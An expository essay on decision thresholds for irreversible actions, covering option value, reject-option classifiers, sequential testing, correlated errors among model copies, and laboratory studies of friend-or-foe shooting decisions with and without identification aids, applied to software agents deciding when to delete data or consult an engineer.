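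The idea comes from work on land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate 1974 paper, considered land that cannot be restored once it is built on. In Fisher and Hanemann's summary of the result, a planner who ignores the chance of learning more about the land's value will always understate the case for preserving it. This holds even if the planner is not averse to risk. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, applies the same reasoning to firms, which usually cannot recover the money they invest but can often postpone investing it.

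Waiting has no option value if it brings no new information, or if the decision maker can't act on what it learns. For example, an agent gains nothing by pausing for ten minutes and then rereading the same file name. The result also holds most reliably for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to delete a database. When the choice is how much to do, the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour doing less.

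In the example, firing an ordinary missile at once is better than waiting only if (1 − p) × 20 is less than 0.5. The option to wait therefore raises the crew's threshold from 80% to 97.5%.

### Checking as a third choice

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule, which is to decline whenever even the best available answer has a higher expected loss than the fixed loss from declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes. If every error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of 0.2, the system should answer yes above a probability of 0.8, answer no below 0.2 and decline in between. It doesn't need an exact probability, since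 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

For an agent, declining usually means checking with someone. Suppose a check costs k and settles the matter, and a wrong act costs C. Acting unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, so the agent should act unchecked only if

1 − p < k / C

If deleting the live database is 1,000 times as bad as asking an engineer, the agent must be more than 99.9% sure that a database is not the live one before deleting it without asking.

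The threshold for acting without asking no longer depends on the cost of a miss. An agent that checks will delete the database if it is disposable and keep it if it isn't, so it never has to accept a miss to avoid a false alarm. Suppose that leaving a test database in place costs 500, perhaps because it holds up a release. If the agent could only act or hold back, its threshold would be 1,000 / 1,500, or 67%. With an engineer available to ask, the threshold is still 99.9%. The cost of a miss does affect the lower threshold. The agent should leave the database alone without asking if the probability that it is disposable is below 1 / 500. If a miss costs less than the check, asking is never worthwhile, and the choice is again between acting and holding back.

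The agent should therefore ask when its confidence is between 0.2% and 99.9%. The range is wide because asking is a small burden compared with losing the records. For many irreversible actions, a company could skip the calculation and require a check every time. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages as typical examples.

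Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of object. *Dynamic Confidence Bands per Action Type* (Assuncao, 2026), a technical disclosure by an individual inventor, proposes two confidence cut-offs for each type of agent action. The agent acts if its confidence is above the higher cut-off, a person reviews the action in full if it is below the lower one, and someone makes a quick check if it is in between. Both cut-offs fall automatically as successes accumulate.

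That may suit chat replies, but it looks dangerous for deletions. An agent that gets one deletion in twenty wrong still has about an 8% chance of making fifty in a row without a mistake. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 deletions without an error.

### When delay is dangerous or the check is unreliable

A hostile aircraft may attack while the crew is waiting. Let r be the chance that it does so before the fighter reports, and let M be the cost of a miss. Waiting now costs k + p × r × M, and the crew should fire at once if

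p > (C − k) / (C + r × M)

With the ship's numbers, the threshold falls from 97.5% when waiting is safe to about 93% when r is 20%, and to 87% when r is 50%. It can't fall below 80%, the threshold for a crew that can't wait. Leaving an old database in place for another day does no harm, so urgency rarely justifies a lower threshold for an agent clearing out test systems.

The check itself can also fail. If an engineer approves a wrong deletion with probability e, the agent should act unchecked only when its chance of error is below k / (C × (1 − e)). If the engineer misses half of all mistakes, the confidence threshold falls only from 99.9% to 99.8%. It falls because the check catches fewer mistakes, and deleting at 99.8% confidence is no safer than before.

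A question may also go unanswered. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, treat this case in a paper on voice agents, which can order goods or unlock doors on spoken command. They adapt Chow's rule to an agent that can ask the user what was meant. If a correct action gains G, a wrong one costs C and a question costs the user κ in effort, the agent should act without asking when

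p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C)

G appears because a wrong action also loses the gain from the right one. With G = 1 and κ = 0.3, an easily reversed action with C = 1 requires a probability of 0.85, and an irreversible one with C = 10 requires 0.97.

If a question succeeds only with probability q, and the agent otherwise stays silent at a cost of M, the threshold becomes

1 − ((1 − q) × (G + M) + κ) / (G + C)

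With q = 0.8 and M = 0.5, the confidence threshold drops from 0.85 to 0.70 for the reversible action, but only from 0.97 to 0.95 for the irreversible one. Unreliable answers are therefore a much weaker reason to stop asking about serious actions than about trivial ones.

Sometimes the agent only needs to let the speaker finish. In a simulation by Latif and colleagues, 15% of requests contained a correction such as "fifty, sorry, fifteen". When the agent acted as early as possible, it used the abandoned words in 38.6% of the corrected requests for high-risk actions. Waiting for the end of the sentence before high-risk actions cut this to 2.4% and added an average of 0.44 seconds. Waiting before every action prevented no more of these errors and added 1.08 seconds.

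### Evidence that arrives piece by piece

Often no single check can settle the matter, and evidence comes in small pieces, such as another sweep of the radar or another line in a log. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a rule for this situation in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. The decision maker adds the natural logarithm of each new piece of evidence's likelihood ratio to a running total. It acts if the total reaches an upper boundary, dismisses the object if the total reaches a lower one, and otherwise gathers more evidence.

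The boundaries depend on the error rates the decision maker will accept. For a false alarm rate of α and a miss rate of β, they are approximately, as *Sequential Hypothesis Test with Online Usage-Constrained Sensor Selection* (2016) derives,

upper boundary = ln((1 − β) / α)

lower boundary = ln(β / (1 − α))

Suppose the navy accepts a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 5%. The upper boundary is then 6.86, so the crew may fire once the evidence is 950 times as probable if the aircraft is hostile as if it is harmless. The lower boundary is −3.00, so the crew may dismiss a track once the evidence is 20 times as probable if the aircraft is harmless. If each radar sweep favours one answer by a factor of 3, the crew needs seven sweeps in a row pointing to a hostile aircraft before it fires, but only three pointing to a harmless one before it dismisses the track.

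Like the Neyman–Pearson cap, these boundaries leave out the base rate. A track that just reaches the upper boundary is 99% likely to be hostile if 10% of tracks are hostile, but only 91% likely if 1% are.

Wald's test saves time because it stops early in clear cases. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, compared it with a test that fixes the amount of evidence in advance. When both errors have the same limit, Wald's test needs between 36% and 75% less evidence on average. The saving grows with the reliability required, from 51% at 95% reliability to 64% at 99.9%. With unequal limits, which irreversible actions usually call for, the slower of the two decisions may take almost as long as the fixed test. For the navy's limits, their formulas give a saving of 73% on harmless aircraft and 43% on hostile ones.

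The sum is valid only if each piece of evidence is new. If a transponder is broken, its tenth failure to reply gives the crew no information that the first did not.

Wald's test sets no limit on how long the crew may keep looking. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, add a deadline whose time may be uncertain. They prove that the two boundaries should move towards each other over time until they meet. Their model treats both errors as equally bad, so the boundaries meet at a probability of 50%. In the ship example, where the errors are not equally bad, they would meet at 80%, since at the last moment the crew can only fire or hold fire. A deadline can therefore justify firing without the extra certainty that was required while the crew could still wait, but it can't justify firing below the basic threshold of 80%.

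The proof requires the penalty for missing the deadline to be at least as large as the expected penalty for a blind guess, which is half the penalty for a wrong decision. If it is smaller, the range of probabilities in which the decision maker should keep waiting may widen with time, because missing the deadline is better than guessing. An agent told to finish a clean-up by Friday is usually in this position, so if it is still unsure on Friday afternoon, it should miss the deadline.

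### Several links in one identification

An action is often right only if several separate judgments are right. Latif and colleagues divide a spoken command into three. The speaker must have been addressing the agent, must have had the authority to give the command, and must have said what the agent thinks it heard. If the agent is 95% sure of each, and the three are independent given the audio, the probability that the action is right is

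0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

That barely clears the threshold of 0.85 for the reversible action and falls far short of the 0.97 for the irreversible one.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because a noisy room makes it harder to tell both who is speaking and what they are saying. But the conclusion holds without it, because the probability that all three judgments are right cannot exceed that of the weakest, which is 0.95 and still below 0.97. The lowest it can be is 0.85, if no two of the errors ever occur together. When each judgment is very likely to be right, multiplying the probabilities gives a figure close to this lower bound.

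In a worked example from Latif and colleagues, someone orders a delivery while a bystander is talking, and the agent can't tell whether the house number is fifteen or fifty. Its confidence is 0.9 that it is being addressed, 0.85 that the speaker is the account holder and 0.55 in the number. The product is about 0.42, so the agent asks, and it places the order once the user answers "fifteen". But even if the answer made the number certain, the product would rise only to about 0.77, which is still too low for an order that is hard to reverse. The answer is enough only if it also confirms that the speaker is the account holder and is addressing the agent.

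To test the idea, Latif and colleagues put a separate decision step between the voice model and its tools. In a simulation of 200,000 proposed actions, 14.0% of actions were wrong under a rule based only on confidence in the words. Adding evidence about who was speaking and to whom cut this to 1.4%. On real recordings, the voice model alone carried out 41.2% of requests in conversation not meant for it, compared with 7.9% with the decision step. The decision step also lowered the share of valid requests served from 88.4% to 84.6%, on the generous assumption that users would have answered every question.

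To delete a database safely, a software agent may have to be right that it is on the test system, that this is the database the engineer meant, that no other program uses it, that a backup exists, and that the command will leave the backup intact. If these five judgments are independent, each must be about 99.98% likely to be correct for there to be a 99.9% chance that all of them are. An agent that reports a single confidence figure may have considered only one of the five.

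### Many copies of one model

A company might try to make up for an uncertain agent by having other copies of the model vote on its decision. This helps only to the extent that the copies make different mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a standard formula for how many independent judges N copies are worth, given the correlation ρ between their errors:

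N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

In their experiments, copies of a small open model traded on the answers to two-choice questions. The correlation between copies, ρ, was about 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Forty copies were equivalent to hardly more, since the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1 / ρ. The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

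Copies share the same training, so they have the same gaps in knowledge and tend towards the same wrong answers. Begin and colleagues trace part of the correlation to preference optimization, a late stage of training that steers a model towards answers that people or another model rate highly. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The study's questions were about common misconceptions, which may have inflated the figures.

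Mixing different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, which still makes ten models worth only about two independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models had more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

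Some of this agreement may only mean that hard questions are hard for everyone. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on how the researcher expects independent models to behave. That matters for explaining the correlation, but much less to a company relying on a second opinion. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases and an independent reviewer is wrong equally often, the reviewer will let through 5% of the model's mistakes. A second copy of the model, if its errors have a correlation of 0.70 with the first's, will let through about 71%.

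Shared errors also change the risk a fleet runs at a given threshold. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI each clean up a different customer's systems, and each deletes a database that has a 0.1% chance of being live. On average, the fleet destroys one live database. If the errors are independent, the number will almost always be between zero and four. If the copies share every error, the number will usually be zero, but one time in a thousand they will destroy all 1,000.

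The average is the same in both cases, so the right threshold is also the same if the harms add up. But a provider that can restore one customer's records in a day may be unable to restore a thousand customers' records. If losing them all together does ten times as much harm as a thousand separate losses, the effective harm of each mistake with fully shared errors is 10,000 instead of 1,000, and the threshold rises from 99.9% to 99.99%. An agent that considers only its own database cannot work out that it needs the higher threshold. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports a related result from Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a scoring rule that looks best to each decision maker can leave everyone worse off when all of them adopt it.

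Acting at the same time also wastes option value. If ten of 1,000 copies act first and the others wait a day, a shared mistake destroys ten databases, and the other 990 copies learn of it before they act.

Shared behaviour can help when the information behind it is accurate. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models traded alongside others who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the models' share of trading grew. When every model received the same false commentary claiming that the asset was overvalued, pricing errors grew with the models' share and reached five to seven times the baseline once they did all the trading. A fleet of software agents might be misled in the same way if they all read a configuration file that wrongly labels a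 live system "test".

### When holding back is the irreversible choice

These thresholds are strict because they treat action as the irreversible step, but sometimes inaction is the irreversible step. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, if nutrients keep flowing into a lake past a certain point, the trout may not return even after the pollution stops. They call a period critical if a regulator who fails to act in it would never find it worthwhile to act later. More information is then worth nothing to a regulator who did not act in that period, so option value favours acting. If the damage becomes permanent only after a delay, expected learning can favour either acting or waiting.

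An agent can face a critical period too. Suppose it notices an unknown account copying customer records at three in the morning. If it waits for an engineer, the copies will be gone and nobody will be able to recover them. Blocking the account might lock out a legitimate user until morning. If we assign a loss of 5 to a mistaken lockout and 1,000 to stolen records, then under the basic formula the agent should block the account once the probability of theft reaches about 0.5%. An agent following a general instruction to ask before doing anything drastic would wait, which would be a serious mistake here.

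Asking too many questions can also do harm. When Latif and colleagues tuned a decision step only to maximise its expected score, it never acted, and it asked a question 78% of the time. In a fleet, the problem grows with the number of agents. If 1,000 agents each ask ten questions a day and each answer takes a minute, the company needs about 20 people answering full time. It will probably assign fewer, and they will start approving requests without reading them. Partnership on AI similarly warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who run it. The formula k / C treats the cost of a check as fixed, but each extra question raises that cost for the others and makes them less likely to get a careful answer.

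A company can often avoid the choice by changing the action. Instead of deleting an old database, the agent could take it offline for a month and see whether anyone complains. The agent needs far less certainty to do this, and no engineer, and the test produces evidence that waiting alone would not. But a month without complaints proves little if the accounts department opens the database only once a year.

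## Experiments on people telling friend from foe unaided

Theory prescribes a threshold for decision makers. To find out which threshold people actually use, psychologists show them figures and ask them to shoot or spare each one, using a computer mouse, a laser emitter or a button marked "shoot". In the experiments below, participants had no automated aid and relied only on what they saw and what the experimenter told them beforehand.

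### A simulated patrol

In Bryant and Smith's experiment, each participant stood at a fixed point in a simulated town while figures walked into view one at a time. Friends wore green Canadian camouflage, carried a C7 rifle and walked away from the participant. Enemies wore olive, carried an AK-47 and walked towards the participant. The fourth cue was whether a figure paused, but the paper is inconsistent about which side did.

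Everyone played the same ten blocks in the same order, with ten friends and ten enemies in each. In the first and last blocks, every figure matched its description. In each of the other eight, two friends or two enemies had one of the other side's cues. For example, two friends might wear olive. A shot that passed within about a metre of a figure counted as a decision to shoot it.

Participants shot more than 80% of the enemies in every block. The share of friends they shot (the false alarm rate) was between 15 and 25% and did not differ reliably from block to block. Bryant and Smith report that discriminability did not change either, but the test results they print for it are identical to those for the false alarm rate, which looks like a copying error. The degrees of freedom also imply that they analysed only 24 of the 30 people they recruited, and they do not explain the difference.

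Their main positive finding is that the threshold shifted when the cues became unreliable. Readers should be careful with it, because Bryant and Smith seem to have interpreted the sign of their measure backwards. They calculate response bias as

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

where H is the hit rate, FA is the false alarm rate and z converts a rate into standard deviations. Someone who shoots 95% of enemies and 40% of friends has a c of −0.70. Someone who shoots only 60% of enemies and 5% of friends has a c of +0.70. A negative value therefore means a readiness to shoot and a positive value means reluctance, but Bryant and Smith read positive values as a tendency to call figures enemies.

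Their own data confirm that a negative c means a bias towards shooting. In the block where two friends walked towards the participant, c was negative, and people shot significantly more enemies and somewhat more friends than in the first block. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, the study of soldiers under threat of shock, uses the same formula and interprets negative values the same way.

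Bryant and Smith conclude that participants became more cautious when some friends had enemy cues, and slightly more ready to shoot when some enemies had friendly cues. With the sign corrected, participants instead leaned towards shooting when friends resembled enemies and towards holding fire when enemies resembled friends, except in the two blocks that altered the pause.

Even the corrected finding deserves little weight. Bias in the first block did not differ significantly from bias in any other block, and bias in the last block differed from bias in only two others. Of all 45 pairs of blocks, 16 differed, with no correction for the number of comparisons.

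The shifts may come from how the friends were dressed rather than from changes of threshold. A participant might normally shoot 20% of friends but always shoot figures in olive. If two of the ten friends wear olive, the false alarm rate rises to 36% although the participant is following the same rule as before. Under the formula, this would count as a greater readiness to shoot. Counting the eight other friends separately would show whether the threshold had changed, but the paper gives only totals for each block. Dressing friends in olive should also reduce discriminability, though with ten friends per block a modest reduction would be easy to miss.

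The soldiers' results are better evidence that ambiguity can make people more willing to shoot. They learned a friendly and an enemy camouflage pattern, then met figures wearing either a pure pattern or a blend with 65% of one and 35% of the other. They shot 11 to 12% of friends with pure patterns and 27 to 29% with blends. The share of enemies they shot also rose, from 73% to 79% averaged over the experiment's two conditions, although harder identification alone should have lowered it.

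### When most of the figures are enemies

Bryant and Smith kept the proportion of enemies at half, but Wilson, Head and Helton (2013) varied it in *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task*. Thirteen students with limited experience of firearms aimed a laser gun at a doorway about six metres away. Every four seconds, a research assistant in a balaclava stepped into the doorway for a second and a half, also holding a gun. The assistant wore a baseball cap backwards to indicate an enemy and forwards to indicate a friend. Each student did 180 trials with 89% enemies and another 180 with 11%.

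The students shot 1% of friends when enemies were rare and 33% when enemies were common. They failed to shoot about 1% of enemies in both conditions.

In theory, the best threshold leads people to shoot a somewhat larger share of friends when enemies are common. But the students could tell the caps apart almost perfectly when enemies were rare, with a d′ of roughly 4.7. If they had kept that ability and treated the two errors as equally bad, the best threshold at 89% enemies would have led them to shoot about 3% of friends.

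A lower threshold alone does not explain the results either. It should have led the students to miss fewer enemies, but the number they missed hardly changed, although it had little room to fall. They did fire about 140 milliseconds sooner when enemies were common, and the students who fired fastest shot the most friends. Wilson, Head and Helton attribute the errors to a failure to hold back a repetitive movement. The same students did a computer version in which they pulled the trigger for every digit except 3, and they fired at 55% of the 3s.

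Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Friendly Fire and the Proportion of Friends to Foes*, made the task more realistic and added a condition with even odds. Participants cleared a floor of a building divided into nine zones, with one person in each. Only the enemies wore hats. Both friends and enemies raised a gun at the participant and fired after one second. Each participant made four circuits with 11% enemies, four with 50% and four with 89%.

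The students shot friends significantly more often as the proportion of enemies rose, but nearly all of the increase came between 50% and 89% enemies, with little change between 11% and 50%. The error rate at 89%, the most important condition, comes from only 28 encounters with friends. The experiment had eight students, the researchers excluded one as an extreme outlier, and each of the remaining seven met four friends in that condition.

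*Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (Wilson, Head and colleagues, 2015), published in *Human Factors*, reports both experiments together, so it does not count as a third result. A computer task also supports the general pattern. In *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2016) tested 30 people with 50, 65, 80 and 95% of the items calling for a response. As the share rose, people responded faster and made more wrong responses. Wilson's doctoral thesis, *Friendly fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (2015), covers six experiments and reports that errors start to climb steeply when the proportion of enemies reaches about two-thirds. It also suggests that making a weapon physically easier to fire may make the problem worse.

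A software agent has no physical response to hold back, so this mechanism may not apply to it, but the base rate still does. After deleting fifty test databases in a row, the agent has some reason to accept weaker evidence that the next one is disposable, but doing so makes it more likely to delete a live database by mistake.

### When targets are rare

In most real searches, targets are rare. Baggage screeners and radiologists, for example, miss more targets because they so seldom encounter one. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that made this "low-prevalence effect" well known. People searching a display missed 7% of targets when targets appeared on 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared on 10%, and 30% when they appeared on 1%. Trained readers also miss rare targets. When researchers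 slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into a clinic's normal workload, the readers missed the cancer 30% of the time.

Part of the effect comes from people setting a stricter threshold for rare targets, as they should under the theory. The rest is harder to defend, because people also give up sooner. Eye-tracking shows that they make fewer eye movements and more often never look directly at the target, and misses of that kind do not depend on the threshold.

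*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found the opposite imbalance to the doorway experiment. Rare targets led to more misses, but false alarms stayed the same, whereas a change of threshold alone should have reduced them. Each session had only a handful of false alarms, so a small change could have gone unnoticed. Still, both experiments suggest that the base rate changes how people look and respond as well as how much evidence they demand.

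According to Kunar, two people reading the same mammogram together in one room were better than a single reader at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Two people reading separately also found more cancers, but this was because the usual shift towards a strict threshold was smaller.

When targets are rare, people sometimes become more willing to count an ambiguous item as a target, as they did in a 2018 experiment by Levari and others that involved sorting simple items into categories. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared this result with the low-prevalence effect in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, and found that the effect of rarity depends on whether people learn if their answers were right. Soldiers and police officers often get very uneven feedback, because they usually find out when they have shot the wrong person but may never learn that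 someone they let pass was an enemy.

### How far people move their threshold

People usually move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) reports experiments from which the shortfall can be calculated. Participants saw photographs of men holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, and had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot".

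In one experiment, 102 students and 51 police officers read a short message before each photograph. On half the trials the message said that the suspect was armed, and this was true 75% of the time. When the message did not mention a weapon, 25% of the men were armed. In another experiment, 102 students received no message, half the men were armed, and the points differed between two blocks. In the first block, students gained or lost 25 points for a decision about an armed man and 5 for a decision about an unarmed man. The second block reversed these values. By the formula for the probability threshold, a student trying to score well should have shot at anyone at least 17% likely to be armed in the first block, but only at those at least 83% likely to be armed in the second.

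The table compares what participants did with what would have been best given how well they could tell guns from other objects. "Best" means the fewest errors for the messages and the highest score for the points.

| Condition | Unarmed men shot | Best | Armed men shot | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message says "armed" | 20% | 38% | 84% | 94% |
| Message does not mention a weapon | 15% | 6% | 78% | 62% |
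| Points favour shooting | 39% | 81% | 81% | 98% |
| Points favour holding fire | 21% | 2% | 60% | 19% |

People shifted their threshold by about 0.22 standard deviations between the two messages, when the best shift was 1.2, and by 0.59 between the two sets of points, when the best shift was 2.9. Both shifts were about a fifth as large as they should have been. People acted as though the message were right only 55% of the time, and as though the more heavily penalised mistake were 1.4 times as bad as the other, when it was actually five times as bad.

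These results may have innocent explanations. Participants knew only that the weapon information would "generally (but not always)" be correct, so they may have underestimated its reliability. In the points experiment, the best strategy was to shoot four out of five unarmed men, which students were understandably unwilling to do for points. They may have followed their own view of how bad each kind of error was. That doesn't explain the results with the messages, because such a view affects where a person's threshold is but not how far it should move when only the base rate changes.

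The shortfall also did limited damage. Participants who received the messages were wrong on about 17% of trials, compared with 14% for the best possible thresholds. When the message said "armed", shifting the threshold all the way would have led them to shoot almost twice as many unarmed men. Shifting it too little therefore protects people when the message is wrong. It is a much bigger problem where the base rate of threats is very low, because the required shift is large and the people harmed by the shortfall are nearly all harmless.

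### What a briefing does to the decision to fire

A dispatcher's message is an everyday form of briefing. Johnson and colleagues estimate from the Guardian's database of police shootings that officers had information from a dispatcher in 64% of cases and information about whether the person was armed in 55%. In November 2014, a police officer responded to a call about someone pointing a gun at people and, within seconds of arriving, shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old who was playing with an airsoft pistol.

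Paul Taylor's *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* used a firearms simulator to test how dispatch information affected 306 serving officers' decisions to shoot. Forensic's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force* gives the results for officers who faced a man who matched the description in the call and quickly pulled a phone from his pocket. Of the officers who had heard only the original call, 28% shot him, compared with 62% of those told in an update that he appeared to be holding a gun and 6% of those told that he appeared to be talking on a phone.

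If all the officers saw equally clear evidence, the threshold moved by about 1.9 standard deviations between the two updates, more than eight times the shift in Johnson and colleagues' experiment. The different methods probably explain much of this gap. Johnson's participants knew that the message was sometimes wrong and saw it fail repeatedly, while Taylor's officers heard about one particular man and what he had in his hand. The officers certainly gave a caller's guess a great deal of weight, but we can't judge whether 62% is too high as a response to the update without knowing how often such updates are right and how the officers weigh the two errors.

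A briefing could make a person start out closer to shooting, so that they need less evidence to decide to shoot, or it could change how they read the evidence. Johnson and colleagues separated these effects with a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, much as in Wald's sequential test. They fitted the model to both the choices and the response times.

Most of the effect came from how people read the evidence. After a message that the suspect was armed, seeing a gun moved people more quickly towards a decision to shoot, and seeing a harmless object moved them more slowly towards a decision to hold fire. Their starting point moved slightly away from shooting. Johnson and colleagues had not expected this, so they ran the points experiment partly to check that their measure of the starting point worked. In that experiment, the starting point moved in the expected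 direction, and the points also changed how people read the evidence.

An observer who has heard that a man is armed is more likely to see a gun. If the commander who decides whether to fire has heard the same tip, the commander may treat the observer's report of a gun as independent confirmation and count the tip twice.

People can also have expectations that don't come from a briefing. When Johnson and colleagues gave students no advance information, the students accumulated evidence for holding fire more slowly if an unarmed man was Black than if he was white. They found no such difference when a message had already given the man's race. In *Signal detection on the battlefield*, researchers put people in a self-protective or a vengeful frame of mind before showing them enemy and friendly insignia. Both frames of mind increased bias, even though the researchers told participants to ignore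 ethnicity, gender and facial expression.

Greitzer and Andrews (2008), in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, argue that a pilot who hears that only the enemy is north of a river may fire too early at the first possible target there. Their paper proposes research and does not test the claim, but the theory explains why such a briefing is dangerous. Taken literally, it sets the base rate at 100%, so no evidence could persuade the pilot that a vehicle is friendly. If the pilot were told "almost only the enemy, as of this morning" instead, what they saw could still change their judgment.

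### Students, games and even odds

The error rates in these experiments don't carry over to a real patrol. Suppose 1% of the people a patrol meets are enemies, and the soldiers shoot 85% of enemies and 20% of everyone else, roughly as Bryant and Smith's participants did. Out of 1,000 people, they would shoot eight or nine enemies and 198 others. No army behaves like that for long, so real soldiers must either use a far stricter threshold or have better evidence. An experiment in which half the targets are enemies can't show which.

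However, more than one laboratory has found a false alarm rate near 20%. *Heart rate of fire*, which used more realistic simulations, found at least one false alarm in about 20% of the scenarios that called for shooting and in about the same share of those that did not. The figure was 6% in scenarios where the level of hostility changed along the way. These rates are per scenario, not per person encountered, so they are only roughly comparable with Bryant and Smith's.

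Many of the participants were students, and training affects performance. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment with messages, police officers made errors on 15% of trials and students on 21%. The officers were slower overall but better at telling guns from other objects. The message affected both groups, so the direction of the effects found in students is more trustworthy than their size.

Danger is harder to reproduce in an experiment. The soldiers in the camouflage experiment received an electric shock for every mistake in one session and a harmless vibration in the other. The shocks did not shift their threshold, but this result doesn't show that fear has no effect. A soldier received the same shock for sparing an enemy as for shooting a friend. If the two errors were equally bad to begin with, making both worse by the same amount leaves the cost ratio unchanged, and the theory predicts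 no shift. In combat, sparing an enemy can get a soldier killed, while shooting a friend usually kills someone else. The shocks were also not very frightening, since average anxiety stayed in the range that counts as low or none.

Most of these tasks didn't let participants defer, which is their largest gap as evidence about irreversible actions. A participant with 650 milliseconds to press one of two buttons can't ask a question, take cover or call for a second opinion. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* comes closer to a real choice. It describes a close-combat drill in which 24 people each faced three role players. All 24 shot the one who was armed and hostile. Six also shot an unarmed person who behaved aggressively, and two shot an unarmed person who was passive. The unarmed role players had instructions to obey any command, so participants could have checked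 quickly by ordering them to stop and show their hands.

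## Experiments on people using automated identification aids

Ordering a stranger to stop and show their hands works only at close range, so at longer range armed forces use electronic aids such as identification friend or foe (IFF). In experiments, people with a working aid shoot far fewer friendly troops, but they perform much worse when the aid gives no signal, responds late or is wrong.

### What a missing reply proves

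A correct reply to an IFF query is close to proof of a friend, unless an enemy has copied the code. Silence is harder to interpret. Enemies don't answer, but neither do friends whose transponders are broken, switched off or missing. Let f be the share of friends among the contacts, and r the share of friends who answer a query. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent contact is a friend is

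f × (1 − r) / (f × (1 − r) + 1 − f)

If there are equal numbers of friends and foes, foes never answer, and friendly transponders answer 99% of the time, the probability that a contact that doesn't answer is friendly is 0.005 / 0.505, or about 1%. If friendly transponders answer only 60% of the time, it is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. If, in addition, nine in ten contacts are friendly, it is 0.36 / 0.46, or about 78%.

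| Share of friends who answer | Silent contact is a friend, if 50% of contacts are | If 90% are | If 99% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% | 91% |
| 60% | 29% | 78% | 98% |

The likelihood ratio of silence is 1 / (1 − r), which is 100 when 99% of friends answer and only 2.5 when 60% do. The ship's crew in the earlier example, with 10% of tracks hostile, needed a ratio of 36 before it could fire, so silence alone would justify firing only if more than 97% of harmless aircraft answered. That rate is hard to reach because it has to include civilians. If one harmless aircraft in ten is an airliner without the military codes, r cannot exceed 90%, however good the equipment is.

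A manufacturer's reliability figure is therefore a poor guide to r. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, cites an estimate that the hardware of an American infantry system is nearly 99% reliable. He expects much lower reliability in use, because some allies will have no transponder and some soldiers will have a damaged one or a flat battery. The shooter's own equipment can also fail, as the IFF on the cruiser Gettysburg did. r is then zero for every friend, and the lack of a reply doesn't help distinguish friend from enemy. A crew that suspects such a fault can check by querying an aircraft it already knows is friendly.

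### Soldiers with live ammunition

Kogler tested how soldiers use an aid that sometimes fails to recognise a friend. Twelve military police officers fired live rounds at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Friends wore standard army camouflage and threats wore tiger stripes. Each run had five friends and ten threats, and each target stayed up for three or four seconds. When a soldier pressed a switch on the rifle, a headset played either "friend" or "unknown". One version of the aid recognised every friend, and the other recognised three of the five. Kogler told them before each run which version they had. The soldiers also wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light.

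The table gives the number of friends shot, out of 60 in each condition.

| Light let through | No aid | Aid recognises 60% of friends | Aid recognises all friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| 2% | 41 | 17 | 0 |

The soldiers failed to engage about one threat in ten, with or without the aid. Querying a target took 1.9 seconds on average, but the aid did not slow the soldiers down overall because they decided faster afterwards.

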